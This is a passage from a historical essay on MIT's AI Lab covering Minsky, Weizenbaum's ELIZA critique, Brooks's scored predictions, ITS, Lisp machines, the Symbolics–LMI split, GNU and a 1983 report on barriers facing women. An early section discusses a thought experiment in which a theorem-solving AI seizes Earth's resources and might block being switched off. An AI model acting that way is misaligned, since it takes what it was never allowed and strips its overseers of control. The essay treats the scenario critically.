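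The three risks reinforce one another. If people do not fully know what they want, they cannot write instructions that rule out every misreading, and a machine that has surpassed its makers may prevent them from correcting the mistake. Minsky did not estimate how likely any of this was or propose a remedy, and nearly all his examples came from fiction. He also did not explain why a small design error would turn a machine against people rather than just make it useless.

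### The machine and the Riemann hypothesis

Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* describes a version of a thought experiment usually credited to Minsky, in which people build a machine to solve the Riemann hypothesis and the machine takes over all of Earth's resources to make supercomputers. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain mathematical function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed.

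The machine in this story has only one goal, to find the answer, and more computing power improves its chances. People are using land, metal and electricity that could go into computers, and they might switch the machine off before it finishes. It isn't hostile to them, but nothing in its goal gives it a reason to spare them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 example, a machine for making paper clips, has a different goal but also seizes resources as an intermediate step. This tendency of different goals to require the same means is called "instrumental convergence".

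A machine clever enough to conquer the Earth would probably realise that its makers did not want that, but this would change its behavior only if it also cared what they wanted. In the story, they gave it nothing to care about except a theorem. A better objection than the machine's intelligence is that designers need not build a machine with one unlimited goal, or give it the means to act on that goal. The argument is a reason not to build such a machine, and does not by itself show that anyone will.

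The evidence linking the idea to Minsky is weaker than usually suggested. The idea does not appear in the 1984 afterword. K. Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, recalled a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play chess might adopt the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers. Drexler wrote this down only in 2015, in a passage reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different words. It directs readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the earliest written source these references lead to. Minsky may well have thought of the idea first, but in conversation, and perhaps with chess as the example instead of the Riemann hypothesis.

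An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and no machine took over the Earth's resources to find it. This does not test the argument, which is about a machine whose only goal is the answer and which can take whatever would help. The proof was found without such a machine, so it cannot show how one would behave. At most, it shows that this problem did not need a planet's worth of computers, and the thought experiment can be restated with a harder problem.

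### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, worried about machines that did exactly what people asked. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words and turning the user's statements into questions. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it could swap the pronoun and ask how long they had been unhappy. If it found no key word, it typed a stock phrase such as "please go on". It understood even less than SHRDLU, which had facts about its blocks.

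People confided in ELIZA anyway. Weizenbaum was shocked that so simple a program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in the subtitle of Uenuma's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, 2026). He was more disturbed that some psychiatrists saw the program as a step towards automated therapy.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can. He distinguished calculating from judging. He argued that a judge or a therapist draws on the experience of living a human life, including being hurt and caring for someone, which a machine lacks. He therefore thought it wrong to give a machine either role, however good its answers became.

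Minsky's fears would go away if engineers could build machines that reliably did what people really wanted. Weizenbaum's objections did not depend on how well the machines worked, so no improvement in the technology could refute them. That also made his position difficult to hold, because he would have had to object even to an automated therapist that helped patients who would otherwise have had no therapist, and to explain to those patients why. In a review, McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". But Weizenbaum had found that people would trust a machine long before it understood them, which the forecasters had missed while trying to predict when machines would understand people.

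### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, the laboratory's last director, tried to make forecasts that he could not reinterpret later. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list on his blog, covering self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to check it every year until 2050. He dated most of the predictions "no earlier than" or "by" a given year and marked the rest "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050 (Brooks, 2018). His latest yearly review is *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). In the summer of 2026 he settled seven more predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

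The scoring favours a sceptic, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Still, these dates were useful in 2018, when many people expected much faster progress. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars, most of them made by company executives in 2017. Eighteen had reached their deadlines by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

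In 2018, Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling the prediction, though he admits that he had no idea at the time what the big thing would be. His timing was good, since language models caught the public's attention in 2023. But they are deep neural networks, so on a plain reading they are not beyond deep learning.

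Brooks says he was too optimistic about conversational agents. He had expected products by 2025 that kept track of long-term context and did not fall into obvious patterns. He credits chatbots with avoiding the patterns but not with keeping track of context. He seems a little hard on himself, since ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations since 2025. Brooks wants more than this, including a memory of events and a model that keeps updating, but his original wording could support either the looser or the stricter standard.

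He predicted that no robot would help old people in and out of bed, wash them and take them to the toilet before 2028, and that none would carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. In the summer of 2026 he marked both predictions correct, because he knew of no reliable demonstration of even one of the care tasks and no plausible demonstration of the delivery. He had also seen no laboratory robot that could cope with the clutter and steps of an ordinary home. He had thought one might be demonstrated as early as 2026, and now thinks his dates for a product, 2030 and 2035, may be too early.

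Brooks's forecasts about driverless taxis are harder to score. He predicted that no large American city would have a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In 2025 he conceded that Waymo, Google's sister company, already had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He refuses to count the forecast as a miss because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. But he agreed to count services with remote help when judging another forecast, that fifty cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. By that rule, the San Francisco forecast was wrong by years. The fifty-city forecast looks likely to hold, since Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, though California had just barred them from freeways.

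No item on the list covers programming or mathematics, where AI has advanced very quickly. In January 2026 Brooks praised coding assistants as real progress in a "high impact, but narrow" field. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

Seven of the predictions about AI and robotics are still open. Brooks expects dexterous robot hands between 2030 and 2040, and no robot as attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also expects no AI system to have an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse" before 2030. He has not yet explained how this could be judged, and his only comment in the table is that he will "need a whole new blog post to explain this".

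## Hacker culture, Lisp machines and free software

The AI Lab's researchers depended on a small group of hackers, many of them undergraduates or dropouts, who wrote its system software and built much of its equipment. The first hackers came from the Tech Model Railroad Club, a student club in MIT's Building 20. Some members painted model trains, while others cared mainly about the control system, a mass of telephone relays and switches that let five people drive trains over the same track. At night they searched the campus for discarded telephone and computer parts to add to it.

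In 1958 Lincoln Laboratory lent the campus the TX-0 computer. A programmer could sit at the TX-0, watch a program run and fix it on the spot instead of waiting for batch processing. Jack Dennis, who supervised it, let club members work on whatever they liked as long as they were learning. They soon moved to a newer machine, the PDP-1. Richard Greenblatt, who later wrote the laboratory's chess program, arrived as a freshman in 1962 and found that the weekly sign-up sheet filled within a couple of hours, including the night slots. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he remembered hanging around in case somebody didn't turn up.

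Minsky encouraged the hackers because his research needed robots, displays and system software that he could not buy, and they would build them for pleasure. Gerald Sussman told Chiou and colleagues that Minsky "bought a lot of toys" and let anyone play with them. Sussman had wandered in as an undergraduate and was teaching a neural network to play tic-tac-toe when Minsky asked why he had made its connections random. Sussman said he didn't want the network to have preconceptions. Minsky replied that it had them anyway and Sussman just didn't know what they were, and he also offered Sussman a paid job. While still a freshman, Sussman sat on the committee that chose a $400,000 memory for the group's computer.

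The hackers believed that anyone who could improve a machine should have access to it and its programs. They carried heavy bunches of keys and sent their youngest members through the ceilings at night to open locked rooms. Richard Stallman, a Harvard physics student, came looking for documentation of their operating system, found there was none, and got a summer job. Stallman (1983) described the hackers' attitude in *The Road to GNU*: "If you can do a good job, go right ahead—whoever you are." The hackers had less respect for the graduate students one floor below, who they thought theorized about computers without understanding them.

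### A timesharing system without passwords

At first the hackers opposed timesharing because they were used to having a fast machine to themselves. But by 1967 Project MAC's Multics was running late, and the AI Group needed a system that could control robots. Ed Fredkin, a friend of Minsky's, spent months persuading Greenblatt to write one. He won over another hacker, Stewart Nelson, by promising that one person could still have the whole computer late at night. Greenblatt and Nelson wrote the core in a few weeks, and the reference page *Incompatible Timesharing System* (ITS) dates the first working version to July 1967. The name was a joke about Project MAC's earlier Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS).

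On CTSS, a user's files were private unless the owner gave a named person permission to read or change them. The designers of Multics went further by attaching a list of authorized users to every file, checking passwords, and requiring anyone who wanted to add a feature to present it to a committee of three. The hackers enjoyed breaking into CTSS, printing its list of passwords and pushing the printout under an administrator's door.

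ITS had no passwords. Anyone could read, change or delete anyone else's files, and alter the operating system while it was running. Users could also see who was logged in and connect to another person's terminal to watch or help.

Eastlake (1972), in *ITS Status Report*, defended these choices under the heading "Is Protection Necessary?" He argued that protection takes up its builders' time, gets in the way of most users and challenges some to defeat it. He reported no significant problems in years of use by hundreds of people. Eastlake was one of the system's programmers, so he was not a neutral witness, but he allowed that the answer might be different for a computer that held sensitive files or could never be allowed to stop. The laboratory had also recently begun to control which new users could store files on the disk.

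ITS was also unusual in that the first program a user saw after logging in was a debugger, DDT. With DDT, the user could stop a running program, look at its memory, change an instruction and carry on. The hackers treated the operating system in the same way. When ITS detected an internal error, it halted, and somebody used a debugger that was always in memory to find the cause. When Multics crashed, its programmers instead printed out the contents of memory, which took an hour or more, and searched the printout for the fault.

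In 1972, two or three people did most of the work on ITS, which often had 16 users at a time, while Multics was planned for hundreds. Each design suited its purpose, and the good record of ITS is evidence only about computing among a small group of colleagues.

The best-known product of this openness was the text editor Emacs. The laboratory's existing editor, TECO, was awkward to use on a screen. Stallman changed it so that users could replace any screen-editing command with a small program they wrote themselves. People began writing collections of commands, sharing them and improving one another's versions. After about two years Guy Steele, another hacker, decided that someone should combine the best of them, and he and Stallman started on Emacs in 1976. Users could still change almost any command, because Stallman had written the built-in ones the same way users wrote theirs.

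The same habits had drawbacks. The hackers found documentation boring, and much of what they knew about the system was only in their heads. They wrote ITS in the machine-level language of one family of computers, the PDP-6 and PDP-10, which made it fast but impossible to move to a different kind of machine without rewriting it. Users had no privacy from anyone who chose to look. These problems were tolerable as long as the group stayed together.

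### Lisp and the machines built for it

A Lisp program consists of lists, and lists are also the form in which it stores its data, so one program can build or change another as easily as it can edit a list of names. For example, `(+ 3 4)` is an instruction to add 3 and 4. It is also a list of three items: a plus sign, a 3 and a 4. The following line turns the addition into a multiplication and runs it:

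`(eval (cons '* (rest '(+ 3 4))))`

In Lisp, putting a quotation mark before `(+ 3 4)` keeps the list as data instead of adding the numbers. `rest` drops the first item, leaving `(3 4)`. `cons` puts a multiplication sign at the front to make `(* 3 4)`, and `eval` runs the new list as a program, which returns 12. In the same way, an algebra program can take a formula apart and rebuild it, and a planning program can build a series of steps and then carry them out.

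Such programs constantly create and abandon lists, and programmers cannot know in advance how long the lists will be. Lisp therefore allocates memory for new lists automatically. It also reclaims memory from lists the program can no longer reach, a process called garbage collection. In 1975 Sussman and Steele designed Scheme, a much smaller dialect of Lisp, at the laboratory. MIT later used Scheme for decades in its introductory programming course.

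This convenience needed a lot of memory and computing power, and by the 1970s the PDP-10 was too small. Lisp stores each item of a list as a pair of addresses, one for the item and one for the rest of the list. The PDP-10 fitted both into one 36-bit word, so each address had 18 bits and could distinguish only 262,144 (2^18) memory locations. Large AI programs needed more, and they also ran slowly when several people shared the machine.

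Greenblatt, Tom Knight and others therefore designed a computer for one person, with circuits and instructions suited to Lisp. After a decade of timesharing, the hackers could again have a machine to themselves. According to a technical summary by Symbolics, a company that later sold such machines, the first model, CONS, was running in 1976, and an improved one, CADR, replaced it in 1978. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports a comparison from Knight's thesis in which a short program for calculating factorials took up 160 bits on the CADR and 576 on the PDP-10. The laboratory built about 35 CADRs and offered them to other MIT research groups for $50,000 each.

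### Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc.

People outside the laboratory also wanted Lisp machines, and the builders agreed that they needed a company to make them, but not on who should run it or how to fund it. Greenblatt wanted to finance production with customers' advance payments instead of outside investment, and some customers were willing to pay about $80,000 in advance. Russell Noftsker, the laboratory's former administrator, wanted venture capital, and most of the builders sided with him. Around 1980 Greenblatt started Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), and Noftsker's group founded Symbolics.

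Stallman called this a "stab in the back". In his account, Symbolics hired away nearly all the hackers, then used accusations of conflict of interest to force LMI's people out of MIT as well. Greenblatt had planned for them to split their time between the company and the laboratory. This left Stallman as "the last hacker", among professors and students who did not know how to maintain the machines. When the laboratory's PDP-10 broke in February 1982, nobody repaired it.

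Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, denied almost all of this. In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, he wrote that a computer manufacturer needed capital and that the others doubted that Greenblatt could run a company. He said Symbolics had hired only four full-time employees and one part-time employee from the laboratory, and argued that the same people would have left even if there had been a single company. He also disputed Stallman's account of Emacs, crediting its creation to Steele and David Moon.

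Weinreb's count does not refute Stallman's main complaint. If two or three people did most of the work on ITS, the loss of five could easily leave the laboratory unable to maintain its own computers. Greenblatt also remembered that most of the original Lisp machine team went to Symbolics. But they had ordinary reasons to go. Stallman suspected that Symbolics destroyed the group on purpose, though the only evidence for this is the group's collapse.

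The two men also disagreed about software. By Stallman's account, the laboratory and both companies shared improvements to the machine's operating system for about a year. On 16 March 1982 Symbolics announced that the laboratory could keep using the company's improvements but could not pass them to LMI. Weinreb replied that these terms were part of the license from MIT, which LMI had also signed, and that LMI kept its own changes private. Graylin and colleagues describe an earlier agreement with Winston, the laboratory's director, that let Symbolics employees use the laboratory's machines and gave the laboratory free internal use of the company's software. "Internal use" would not normally include giving the software to a competitor, so Symbolics was probably within its rights, though it was ending the cooperation that Stallman valued most.

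Stallman responded by reading Symbolics' documentation and writing his own versions of its new features, which LMI could then use. He kept this up for well over a year. Weinreb wrote that Symbolics several times caught Stallman looking at its code, and that Stallman's work covered only small improvements and never affected the company's business.

Neither company lasted. LMI went bankrupt in the late 1980s, and Symbolics' product sales fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. By then, cheaper general-purpose computers could run Lisp well enough for most buyers, and Weinreb admitted that he and his colleagues had been slow to accept this.

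### From the dispute to GNU

Stallman decided that he could not rebuild the old community at MIT, which wanted to license any useful software its staff wrote. On 27 September 1983 he announced that he would write a complete operating system, called GNU for "GNU's Not Unix", and let everyone share it. In *Initial Announcement*, Stallman (1983) gave the golden rule as his reason: "if I like a program I must share it". He would therefore not sign a license or nondisclosure agreement that stopped him from sharing programs.

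Richard Stallman chose to model GNU on Unix, a widely used system from Bell Labs, partly because Unix already defined how its parts fitted together. Volunteers could therefore write replacements for different parts separately, and each replacement should work with the rest. GNU kept the hackers' practice of sharing code, but it followed Unix in having passwords and file permissions, unlike the completely open machine on which the hackers had learned to share.

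Stallman called a program free if its users could run, study, change and share it, whether or not they had paid for a copy. He needed a license to protect these freedoms, because a company could otherwise improve a free program and keep the improved version secret. He had distributed the first Emacs on condition that users send him their extensions, but the GNU General Public License (GPL), which he first released in 1989, lets people change a program for their own use without publishing anything. The author keeps the copyright and gives everyone permission to copy and change the program. Anyone who distributes a changed version must offer its source code, the form that programmers can read and edit, under the same license.

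Linux is the best-known example. By the early 1990s, GNU had most of the parts of an operating system but no finished kernel, the central program that controls the hardware. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, wrote one. He soon put it under the GPL, which Linux still uses, as the Linux Foundation's *What 30 Years of GNU Means to You* (2013) notes. Android phones run on Linux, so a manufacturer that adapts the kernel for a new phone must make its version's source code available. Much other open-source software has looser terms. The MIT License, for example, lets a company build a closed product from shared code.

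### Who could show their skill

Women at the AI Lab and the neighboring Laboratory for Computer Science published *Barriers to Equality in Academia* in 1983, seven months before Stallman's announcement. The report makes it hard to believe that the wider community judged people by their abilities, as the hackers said they did. It grew out of a list of incidents compiled by 19 graduate students and research staff, who asked readers to cite them only as a group, MIT Computer Science Female Graduate Students and Research Staff. The group included Jeannette Wing and Deborah Estrin, who both became prominent computer scientists.

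They began meeting weekly in the fall of 1981 and gave the list to the faculty the next April. In the fall of 1982, 19 of the computer science graduate students were women, or 12.1 percent, compared with 18, or 13.7 percent, four years earlier.

Some of the incidents concerned access to machines, which the hackers prized. One woman shared a computer with a group of men, and a male student would physically push her, but not the men, away from it in the middle of her work. When other women asked how to do something on the system, a man did it for them instead of explaining. Colleagues ignored women's technical questions and then answered the same questions from men. Male students sent obscene messages over the computer system, and a student asked a teaching assistant to sit on his lap and tell him what he had missed in a lecture.

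Women also had difficulty with informal contact. The hackers had learned from one another by staying late and eating together, and Sussman got his job by wandering in and starting to program. Women who joined technical conversations over lunch often found that men took it as romantic interest, and some stopped joining in. Women also heard that they were too feminine to succeed, or too aggressive. Yet the directors of both laboratories agreed that everyone the department admitted was qualified.

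The women changed some details to protect people's identities and did not measure how common each kind of incident was. They described professors and students across both laboratories, not the hackers in particular, and said that many of the problems also existed at other institutions. Even so, the pattern is a serious objection to the hackers' claim, because a community can judge people fairly by their skill only if they have the same chance to acquire and show it.

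Peter Elias, the department's associate head for computer science, was "surprised and dismayed" by the extent of the problems. Some men began meeting weekly to discuss their own behavior. Others were angry that the women had made the matter public, and in a few cases the harassment got worse. Secretaries had felt that some items in the first version of the list demeaned them, and the women removed those items.

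The women recommended that teachers call on women as often as on men, that people in meetings let others finish speaking, and that anyone who saw unfair treatment object to it. They said professors should be careful about asking students for dates. They also wanted the department to recruit more women and keep records of students who left early. They asked for a written policy, a committee to carry it out and a formal grievance procedure, whereas Eastlake had relied on "moral suasion" to keep order on ITS.
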